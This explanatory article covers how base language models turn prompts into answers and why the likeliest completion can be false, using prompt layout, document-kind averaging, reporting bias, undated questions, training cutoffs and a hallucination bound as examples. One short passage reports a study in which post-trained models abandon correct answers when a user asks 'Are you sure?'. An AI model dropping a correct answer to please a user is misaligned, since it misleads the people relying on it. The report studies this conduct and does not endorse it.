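# How language models complete factual questions, and why the likeliest answer can be wrong

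## How a base model completes a question

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting it until its predictions fit that writing. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are base models that have been trained further, in a stage known as post-training. To get a fact from a base model, a user has to supply the beginning of a text (the prompt) whose natural continuation (the completion) contains the fact. Training rewards likely continuations, which can be false.

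Take an invented prompt, "Q: Did the team make the playoffs? A:". A base model might continue it in any of these ways:

- "Yes."
- "No, they finished fourth."
- "Q: Who was their top scorer?"
- "It came down to the last afternoon of the season. With ten minutes left and the scores level, the home side…"

Each of the four continuations fits some kind of web page. Fan sites list questions with short answers, quiz sheets leave the answers blank, and sports columnists often open match reports with a question. The prompt doesn't name a team or a season. Adding them would make some continuations more likely and others less, but all four would still be possible.

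### Tokens and the probability of an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) splits "I like cats." into five tokens ("I", "like", "cat", "s" and the full stop) and puts a typical vocabulary at around 100,000. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Germany is", most of the probability should go to "Berlin", much less to "Bonn" and less again to "Paris". Bonn gets some because it was the West German capital and is described as the capital in plenty of older text.

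*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes training as working one position at a time. At each position, the model receives the preceding text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to lower the average penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, a false sentence about the playoffs changes the parameters in the same way as a true one.

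Most answers run to several tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model as a probability for every finite sequence of words, from which the next-word probabilities follow by conditioning on the words so far. Multiplying those next-word probabilities gives back the probability of a whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(a₁ … aₙ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

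Jurafsky and Martin use the prompt "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", whose answer, "Charles Darwin", has two tokens. Suppose "Charles" has probability 0.6 after the prompt, and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after the prompt and "Charles" (both numbers are invented). Then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the likeliest complete answer may not begin with the likeliest first token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first token of the answer to the playoff question is "No" with probability 0.35 and "Yes" with probability 0.30. The line usually ends after "Yes", with probability 0.8, so the complete answer "Yes" has a probability of 0.24. If the four tokens of ", they finished fourth" have probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, the complete answer "No, they finished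 fourth" has a probability of about 0.003. "Yes" is therefore about eighty times as likely, because the probability of "No" is spread over dozens of wordings.

### From probabilities to text

A decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose the words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same completion, but that completion is not always the most probable one. In the example, greedy decoding would start with "No" because 0.35 is higher than 0.30. If each later token were also the most probable at its step, it would produce the answer with probability 0.003, even though another answer has probability 0.24.

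Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over a hundred runs, about 35 completions would begin with "No" and 30 with "Yes", even though the model is the same in every run.

Temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The model produces a raw score uᵢ for each token, and the token's probability is exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where τ is the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the probabilities at τ = 1 are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The highest probability rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 all four are nearly equal. Changing the temperature never changes their order, so if a false answer is the most likely, a lower temperature makes it come up more often.

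For long texts, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that decoding for maximum likelihood produced repetitive, generic prose, while unrestricted sampling picked very improbable tokens and in one case produced an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. For short factual answers, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling depends mostly on what one wants to measure. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that greedy decoding yields one fixed output per question, whereas sampling at temperature 1 estimates how the model performs on average.

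### Four layouts for one question

The simplest prompt is a question alone, such as "Did the team make the playoffs?" On a web page, a question like this is often followed by another question or by more of the writer's own text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, shows several completions of this kind from GPT-3, the company's base model of 2020. GPT-3 responded to a question about the purpose of a list in a short program with four options lettered A to D, as in a multiple-choice quiz. It responded to "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" with "What can you learn from socks?" and continued as a mock interview. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022)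 gives a similar example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. He said a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike attributed this to GPT-3 trying to guess the pattern, as if the request appeared on a random webpage.

A question-and-answer layout makes a base model more likely to continue a question with an answer. Shanahan (2022) points out in *Talking About Large Language Models* that people seldom write a question followed by its answer in ordinary prose, but plays and film scripts are full of exchanges with a speaker's name before each line. A developer can therefore make an answer the likeliest continuation by putting a hidden preface before the user's question, with a description of a knowledgeable assistant and a couple of sample exchanges.

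A few-shot prompt adds solved examples before the question: "Q: Did the team win its opening match? A: No. Q: Did the team change its coach? A: Yes. Q: Did the team make the playoffs? A:". The model is then very likely to continue with a single word rather than a match report. The examples don't change the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples and called a prompt with none "zero-shot". It described zero-shot prompts as sometimes unfairly hard, since even a person might not know what format to use for "a table of world records for the 200m dash". Qian and colleagues use five examples for much the same reason. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still improve results, which suggests that examples convey the task and the format more than facts.

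A factual question can be rewritten as a sentence with a gap. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) repeats an example from earlier work, in which "Who developed the theory of relativity?" becomes "The theory of relativity was developed by ____". Models such as BERT read the words on both sides of a gap, but the base models behind today's assistants read from left to right, so the gap has to come at the end. In "That season the team ____ the playoffs", they could use only "That season the team" to fill the gap, and almost anything could follow those words. Scores on factual tests also vary with the layout of the prompt.

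In all four layouts, the model has no document to consult. Roberts and colleagues called this closed-book question answering because the model, like a student in a closed-book exam, must rely on what it has already memorised. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models and found that accuracy rose sharply at every size when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### Scoring listed answers or letting the model write

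An evaluator can have the model generate an answer and then grade it. Alternatively, the evaluator can add each candidate answer to the end of the prompt and compute the probability the model assigns to it, without generating any text. A candidate's score is usually the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is the logarithm of the product above. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

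Whether a test scores the probability of each candidate answer or marks a written answer often depends on the kind of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, uses probabilities for base models and has instruction-trained models write freely. Written answers may be the only option for closed commercial models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) marks them because those models' probabilities are not accessible. When probabilities are used, the candidates can be full answers, each scored without the alternatives in the prompt, or letters that refer to options in the prompt. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares these two formats across 22 models.

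Comparing the probabilities of the listed answers shows which one is likeliest, but not whether the model would write any of them. Suppose that after the bare playoff question "Yes" has probability 0.03 and "No" has 0.02, with the other 0.95 spread over further questions, match reports and other text (these numbers are also invented). If the team did make the playoffs, the model is scored as correct because "Yes" is likelier than "No". Qian and colleagues define two finer measures that show the difference. One is the probability of the right answer among the listed options, which here is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. The other is the plain probability of the right answer, which is only 3%, so a user who let the model write would rarely see it.

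### What a prompt really asks

Shanahan's general explanation for this is that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to follow that string, given the statistics of public English text, even though the question appears to be about the Moon landing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. By the same procedure, the model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire". The first completion is a fact about the world, the second is a line in a rhyme, and the third is a fact about a novel, but the procedure does not distinguish between them. It also does not distinguish between the result of a playoff and the usual way of writing about one.

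Shanahan accepts that a model can store knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) adds that the earlier paper was meant to criticize the loose use of words like "belief", not to dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors. Shanahan thinks such words apply first of all to creatures that can investigate the world for themselves.

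Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, replies to the general view (without mentioning Shanahan) in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. Demski argues that base models "know a lot about the world" because text is real data about the world, but that they lack "handles", convenient ways for a user to get at what they know. A user can type a heading with a title and a date, but the model will also draw inferences from the heading's form and omissions, and the user cannot see what it has inferred. Demski would rather train models on text explicitly labelled with author, date and type of document, and let users set those labels directly. Demski admits that this would still leave open how the model generalises beyond its training text.

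These positions are mostly compatible. Shanahan explains why a fluent completion is weak evidence that something is true, and Demski explains why a wrong completion is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. They conflict over one claim in Shanahan's first paper, that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts. Newer evidence goes against that claim, at least on its plain reading. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models as they processed true and false statements, some of them negated. The classifiers separated true from false at or near the maximum possible accuracy in every model, including base models. Several base models still judged the negated statements badly when asked. Because such a classifier learns from labelled examples, its success shows that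 the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

### What post-training changes

In Laubrock's experiment, post-training fixed those bad answers. The InstructGPT paper describes what such training involves. About 40 contractors wrote example responses to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushed the first model towards outputs that the second one scored highly. The resulting model still produces one token at a time, but it has been trained to produce a response the contractors would prefer rather than the text that would probably come next, so it now responds to "Did the team make the playoffs?" as a request.

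Base-model behaviour still matters for assistants, because an assistant starts from the base model's parameters and whatever facts they hold. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described post-training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. That figure is from 2022, and Demski describes current frontier research as heavily focused on reinforcement learning, so post-training may contribute more to later assistants than it did to InstructGPT.

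Post-training also introduces errors. InstructGPT answered the question about eating socks with a serious discussion of theories about why people might need to. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested how models respond when a user replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer. The three base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models abandoned correct answers more readily, especially when they had been less certain. This tendency was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model only imitates example responses.

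## Why the likeliest answer to a playoff question can be false

The question "Did the team make the playoffs?" doesn't name a team, so no fact about any team can answer it. A base model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" then depend on where such questions appear in its training text and which answer usually follows them.

### An average over kinds of document

If every document belongs to exactly one kind, the probability of an answer is an average of its probabilities within each kind. The weights are the probabilities of the kinds, given the prompt:

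P(answer | prompt) = sum over document kinds of P(document kind | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, document kind)

Suppose the question comes up in recaps of good seasons, in complaints about bad ones and in reading exercises for schools. Suppose also that the layout leaves only "Yes" and "No" as possible completions. With invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Kind of document | Weight, given the prompt | "Yes" within this kind | Product |
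|---|---|---|---|
| Recaps of good seasons | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Complaints about bad seasons | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Reading exercises | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.56 |

"Yes" has a probability of 0.56 and "No" has 0.44, so greedy decoding always produces "Yes", even if the person asking has in mind a team that finished last.

Extra words in the prompt can change the weights. Suppose the question follows "What a shambles of a season", a phrase that is six times as common in complaints as in recaps or exercises (this figure is also invented). Multiplying the complaints' weight by six and rescaling gives 0.20 for recaps, 0.72 for complaints and 0.08 for exercises. The probability of "yes" drops to 34%, so the tone of the prompt has reversed the likeliest answer even though the model still has no record of this team.

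The formula is the ordinary rule for averaging over cases. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used a version of it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why few-shot prompts work. One of their examples is the short biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred this pattern should complete "Marie Curie was" with a nationality, and GPT-3 did rank "Polish" first. Xie and colleagues proved that the weight on every wrong pattern shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided the right pattern is distinct enough from the others. Their proof covers an idealised case, in which the model is perfectly trained and a simple statistical process generates all the text. A bare playoff question gives the model no examples to narrow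 down the possibilities.

Real models seem to respond to the kind of document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website in front of each training document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the rest. They then tested the model on the same common-sense questions with different addresses in the prompt, keeping its parameters fixed. It scored 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

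This is close to the labelled training that Demski proposed, and it gives users one of the controls that Demski found missing. Ordinary base models offer less of this control. When Gao and colleagues put made-up web addresses suited to each task in front of a conventionally trained model's prompts, its average score over ten tests rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

Training with labels can also make a model worse at completing short prompts when the user leaves the labels out. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. For some models, half of the training strings carried labels identifying the grammar, while the other models saw no labels. Given the first five symbols of a string and no label, the models trained without labels produced a grammatical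 string 81% of the time, and the models trained with full labels never did. By 25 symbols the two groups were about level, at 82% and 83%. A playoff question is also a very short prompt, but these grammars contain no facts, so the result applies to playoff questions only by analogy.

A model may also infer what kind of speaker is about to answer. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes classifiers trained on the internal activity of Alpaca, a small assistant model, while it processed a question. The classifiers could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true before it began to answer. They might only have detected topics on which Alpaca was weak, as the researchers note. But weak topics don't explain as easily why further training on untruthful answers made the model less truthful on unrelated questions.

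### Naming a team that missed out

In December 2025 the Kansas City Chiefs lost to the Los Angeles Chargers and were eliminated from National Football League (NFL) playoff contention. Their elimination ended a run of ten straight playoff appearances, according to the league's report, *Three-time-reigning AFC champion Chiefs officially eliminated from playoff contention*. So the true answer to "Did the Kansas City Chiefs make the playoffs in the 2025 season?" is no.

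A base model's training text might include a few reports of this, so that everything it has stored about the Chiefs, taken together, favours "No" by 1.2 to 1. Without that information, the odds of "Yes" would be 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Dividing by 1.2 gives odds of 1.06 to 1, a probability of 51.5%, so "Yes" is still the likelier answer even though the model's only information about this team favours "No".

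A stronger memory would change the answer to "No". If the memory favoured "No" by 3 to 1, the odds of "Yes" would fall to 0.42 to 1, a probability of 29.8%. The answer switches when the memory favours "No" by 1.27 to 1, which exactly cancels the advantage that the text gives "Yes".

The real rate of qualification is lower than 56%. According to Reynolds, in *Neil Reynolds' 2025 end of season Power Rankings*, 14 of the 32 teams went through to the playoffs that season, which is 43.75%. Starting from that figure, the weak memory is enough:

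| Memory in favour of "No" | "Yes", starting from the text (56%) | "Yes", starting from the league (43.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 43.75% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 51.5% | 39.3% |
| 3 to 1 | 29.8% | 20.6% |

In the middle row, the model has stored the same information about the Chiefs in both columns. Its answer is false in one and true in the other only because the starting points differ. So a model can give a false answer even when it has stored some trace of the truth.

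The calculation is simpler than what a real model does. It assumes that the memory shifts the odds by the same factor in every kind of document, and that naming the team doesn't change how much weight each kind gets. In practice, the name "Chiefs" would probably make recaps of good seasons more likely. Swapping one starting point for another is also easy on paper, but dividing an answer prior out of a real model's scores requires methods that have their own problems.

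Several things can produce a false "Yes" about the Chiefs, and they call for different remedies:

- The prompt leaves out the team or the season. Adding it may be enough.
- The training text over-represents some teams, or some moments in a season, because of who writes about playoffs and when. Better wording may help, and so may correcting for the bias.
- The model's memory of the result is too weak to outweigh that bias. More training text about the season would strengthen it.
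- The season ended after the training data did. The model then needs a document or a search engine.

### What people write about, and what happens

Reporting bias is the gap between how often events appear in text and how often they happen in the world. People rarely state what everyone assumes and talk a lot about what is unusual, so text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites an example from Gordon and Van Durme, in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

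For playoffs the bias could go either way. Winning teams play more games and attract more coverage, which favours "Yes". But the elimination of a team like the Chiefs also makes news, unlike another quiet year for a team that seldom qualifies. The 56% in the example is invented, and the real figure might be below the league's 43.75%.

Larger models may be less prone to this. Earlier studies had found that smaller models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colour of everyday objects and concluded that very large models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, could overcome some of this bias. That is good evidence that models don't just repeat whichever words most often occur together. It is weaker evidence about the playoff question, because an object's colour is a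 general fact that a model can learn once and reuse. A large model has probably also stored the fact that 14 of 32 teams qualify, but that fact may not influence the next token after "Did the team make the playoffs?"

People also bias the answers by asking about some teams more than others. Suppose they ask about each playoff team three times as often as about each of the others (an invented ratio). The 14 playoff teams then account for 42 questions for every 18 about the rest, so the true answer is "Yes" 70% of the time. For more questions from the same people, 70% is a better starting point than 43.75%, the share of all 32 teams that make the playoffs. But a model that learned the 70% rate would do badly if an evaluator asked about every team once. Fans probably ask most when a team's place is in doubt or has just been decided, so the mix of teams they ask about also differs between December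 and June.

When the evaluator scores answers for all 32 teams on the list, a model with no information about individual teams does best by always answering "No". It is right about 18 teams, or 56.25%, and wrong about every team that made the playoffs. Always answering "Yes", as greedy decoding would if "Yes" had the 56% probability found in the text, scores 43.75%. Sampling at the league's true rates scores 0.4375² + 0.5625², or 50.8%, on average. Using the real rate instead of the text's rate raises the greedy score from 43.75% to 56.25%, but the model still can't identify any playoff team, so a higher score over the whole league may not reflect better information about individual teams.

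### A question without a year

A model that has stored every season's result can still give a false answer to "Did the Chiefs make the playoffs?" Suppose that, because the question gives no date, the model puts 0.9 of the weight on text about the 2015 to 2024 seasons and 0.1 on text about 2025 (both numbers are invented). The Chiefs made the playoffs in all ten of the earlier seasons but not in 2025, so "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 and is wrong for a user who means the 2025 season. Adding "in the 2025 season" to the prompt would correct the answer.

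People seldom include an expression of time in their questions. In *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2021) estimated that fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a widely used collection of real Google searches, contain one. They call a question time-sensitive if it contains an expression of time, if changing that expression changes the answer, and if answering takes some reasoning about time. An example is "Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007?"

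In *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions* (2024), Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues studied whether models can notice that a question is missing a date. They labelled 8,162 questions by hand and found 3,879 that were ambiguous about time, such as "Who was the president of NBC Universal?". They drew partly on collections chosen because they contain such questions, so the share in ordinary use may be lower. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 labelled nearly every question ambiguous and was right 48% of the time, while labelling none of them ambiguous would have been right 52% of the time.

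They got better results indirectly, by adding "as of 2001?" or another year to the question, having the model answer each version, and counting the question as ambiguous if the answers differed. The best combination of model and search method reached 65%. Since the method depends on the model's own answers, it can miss a change the model never learned, or report a change when the model has just made a mistake. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

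A playoff question may be ambiguous even if it names a year. NBC's *NFL teams eliminated from the 2025 playoffs* uses "2025 playoffs" for the games of January 2025, which closed the 2024 season, and lists the Jacksonville Jaguars among the eliminated teams. NFL Spin Zone's *These 2 NFL teams finished with a winning record* uses the same phrase for the games a year later, at the end of the 2025 season, in which the Jaguars played. The answer to "Did the Jaguars make the 2025 playoffs?" is therefore "No" in the first usage and "Yes" in the second, and a model trained on both pages has both usages in its training data.

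Assistants have made mistakes of this kind. In 2025, users found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?", usually with a probability near 100%. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one. GPT-4.1 also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning behaved the same way.

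One explanation is that the model averages over the kinds of document the question could appear in. Most text that mentions Obama serving as president was written while he was in office, so the question makes an article from those years likely. A variation on the test fits this explanation. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "Yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% when the date was 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so that date appears in a lot of writing about the Second World War.

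The wrong answer about mammoths may have a separate cause. ChatGPT correctly answered "No" about Neanderthals, Steller's sea cows and several other extinct animals, and about mammoths when the question specified mainland ones. News sites have run many stories about the last mammoths, which survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, for thousands of years longer than expected, and "still alive" is a natural phrase in such stories. When asked to explain its "Yes", Gemini interpreted the question differently and said that mammoths had lived through many Decembers. That is true, but few people would mean the question that way, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

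These were informal checks on a handful of prompts, and the models had been post-trained, so the results are only suggestive about base models. GPT-5 also got the mammoth question right in other trials, so the error doesn't always occur.

### When the training data ends

When a question gives no date, a base model often answers as if it were years before the end of its training data. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked the questions without dates to Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training data ran to September 2022. Its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training text has too little about the most recent years, which makes sense because people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

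But the model did contain much of the newer information. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on the 2022 answers to some of the questions, with no date in the prompts, and its score on other questions for that year rose by as much as 62% in relative terms. They chose training questions that the model already sometimes answered correctly, so that the training would steer it towards newer facts it had stored rather than teach it new ones. Training it in the same way on the answers for 2010 multiplied its score for that year by up to 2.8. Adding "as of" and a year to the prompt, along with some dated examples, also helped, but less than the extra training.

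A base model may not consistently treat any one year as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave prompts such as "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is" to two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data ran to the end of 2023. The years in the base models' completions averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the size and the stage of training, and the chosen years had probabilities of only about 4% to 6%. After the first stage of post-training, both sizes answered 2023 every time they named a year.

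Verb tenses gave a much later date for the same base models. The researchers had models complete "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and looked for the first year where "is", "are" and "will" were more likely than "was" and "were". Across 13 base models, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The larger OLMo 2 base model switched tense at 2024 but gave the current year as about 2016.

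Developers often state the current date in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the assistant receives before the conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 351 years on a small model that had been trained with such a line. The model named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses switched at the right year in only 1.7% of cases. Of the newer models they tested, one from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family did best on verb tenses, which switched at the right year in 53% of cases, and it named the right year 100% of the time. A stated date should make an assistant more likely to take "the playoffs" as the latest ones, but these results give some reason to doubt that the assistant updates everything that depends on the current date.

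A stated date can also affect a model's answers to questions that don't depend on it. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing the date in the system prompt changed models' scores on standard tests, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. The researchers had another model check whether the answers depended on the date, and it flagged none of MMLU's 14,042 questions. The date may serve as a further clue to what kind of document the model is completing.

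Adding a date to the prompt doesn't give a model a result that came after its training data. A base model whose data ended in the summer of 2025 would have text about the Chiefs reaching the playoffs in ten straight seasons, but none about the result of the next season. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula, the chance that an unbroken run of n successes continues is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 11/12, or about 92%. "Yes" would be a reasonable forecast, but it would be false because the Chiefs missed the playoffs that season. The only way to correct the answer is to give the model newer text, in training or in the prompt.

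A false answer can also become true over time. On 1 December 2026, the league's *NFL playoff picture* (2026) gave the Chiefs a 99% chance of reaching the next playoffs. They won again two days later, and Sports Illustrated's *2026 NFL Playoff Picture, Week 13* (2026) put them above 99%, with five weeks of the regular season left. Someone who asks in early December 2026 whether the Chiefs made the playoffs presumably means the 2025 season, so the answer is no. By mid-January, the same question will be about the 2026 season, and the answer will almost certainly be yes. A model trained only on data up to the summer of 2025 would probably answer "Yes" both times.

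## Why a well-calibrated model still states falsehoods

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Most of the false answers in the playoff examples came from probabilities that matched the world poorly. Better training text and clearer questions would still leave some false answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets three in ten of its 70% answers wrong. For some kinds of fact, a base model that fits its training text well has to produce falsehoods, at a rate one can estimate in advance.

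Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this for models trained on error-free text. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Their opening example is the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

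### Using a language model to tell true from false

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. A model that writes only true statements must in some sense separate them from false ones, so if nothing in the training text distinguishes the two, the model will write some false statements.

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. A base model gives each string x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the strings in E. The training text follows a distribution, p, that gives every string in E a probability of zero.

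They then set up a classification problem, "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are true strings drawn from p, and the other half come from E, with every error equally likely. A classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a string valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise label it an error. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is:

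err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings the rule labels valid and the total probability that those strings have in the real text.

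Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of text states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often and always correctly, and that a model has memorised 800 of them. It gives each memorised statement the right probability, 1/1,000. For the other 200 people it has memorised only the names, so it spreads each person's 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. With 364,000 possible false statements, the threshold is 1/364,000. The true statements about the 200 people each have a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the rule wrongly rejects them. They make up a fifth of the true items, or 10% of the whole test, and the rule gets everything else right, so err_iiv is 0.1. Since δ is zero, the model must produce falsehoods at a rate of at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

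The proof treats the strings above and below the threshold separately. A false string above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because that is how often the test draws it, but more than 1/|E| to err, so it counts at least double there. Suppose the strings below the threshold have a total probability of 20% in real text. Their total probability under the model must also be 20%, give or take δ. At most |V| of these strings are true, and none has a probability above 1/|E|, so the true strings have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|. The model assigns the rest to false strings.

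### Why training tends to make δ small

The bound leaves a way out, because a model with a large δ can have few errors or none. Here are three models that have memorised the same 800 birthdays and differ only in how they treat the other 200:

| Treatment of the 200 missing birthdays | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a date as often as the text gives one | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 0 |
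| Guesses half as often, repeats memorised birthdays more | 0.1 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 0.04 |
| Outputs "I don't know" instead of guessing | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | infinite |

The last column gives the logarithmic penalty that pretraining minimises, averaged over new text from the same source. The model that states the most falsehoods has the lowest penalty. The model that never states a falsehood has an infinite penalty, because it assigns zero probability to 200 true statements that appear in the text. A real model would assign them a tiny probability and receive a large finite penalty.

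To make the general argument, Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling so that all the probabilities again add up to one. They show that δ equals how steeply the average penalty changes as s moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s, in one direction or the other, would lower the penalty, so the model could still be easily improved. Any model flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

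A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since δ compares only two totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every plausible string the same probability would have a δ of zero without containing any information. But real base models often meet stricter standards. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities match its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterward.

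The same bound would apply to any method that fits a probability distribution to text this closely, whether or not it produces one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is useful only if we know something about err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues analyze it for what they call arbitrary facts, where nothing else in the text helps predict the answer. In their model, each question has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of every other question. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

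For such facts, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten training examples each give one person's birthday: six give Einstein's, two give a local mayor's, and two are obituaries of different people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. Half of the four people have birthdays that appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20% because it is divided by the ten examples rather than the four people.

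The singleton rate matters because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday mentions are one-offs, then about 20% of the birthday mentions in further text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data. The model may well have memorised the two obituaries, but the errors the theorem predicts are about people whose obituaries were not in the data.

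This gives the best-known example in the paper: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full statement holds with 99% probability and subtracts some corrections. With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/|E| lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the term with N lowers it by another half point, to about 19% when δ is zero. With a million examples, that term lowers it by nearly 12 points, to only about 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound by repeating every fact it has seen and guessing evenly among the possible answers to the rest.

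The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since capitals appear in text over and over. It also suggests that models are more likely to be wrong about the result of a small-town youth league, which perhaps only one page reports, than about whether the Chiefs made the playoffs, which thousands of pages report.

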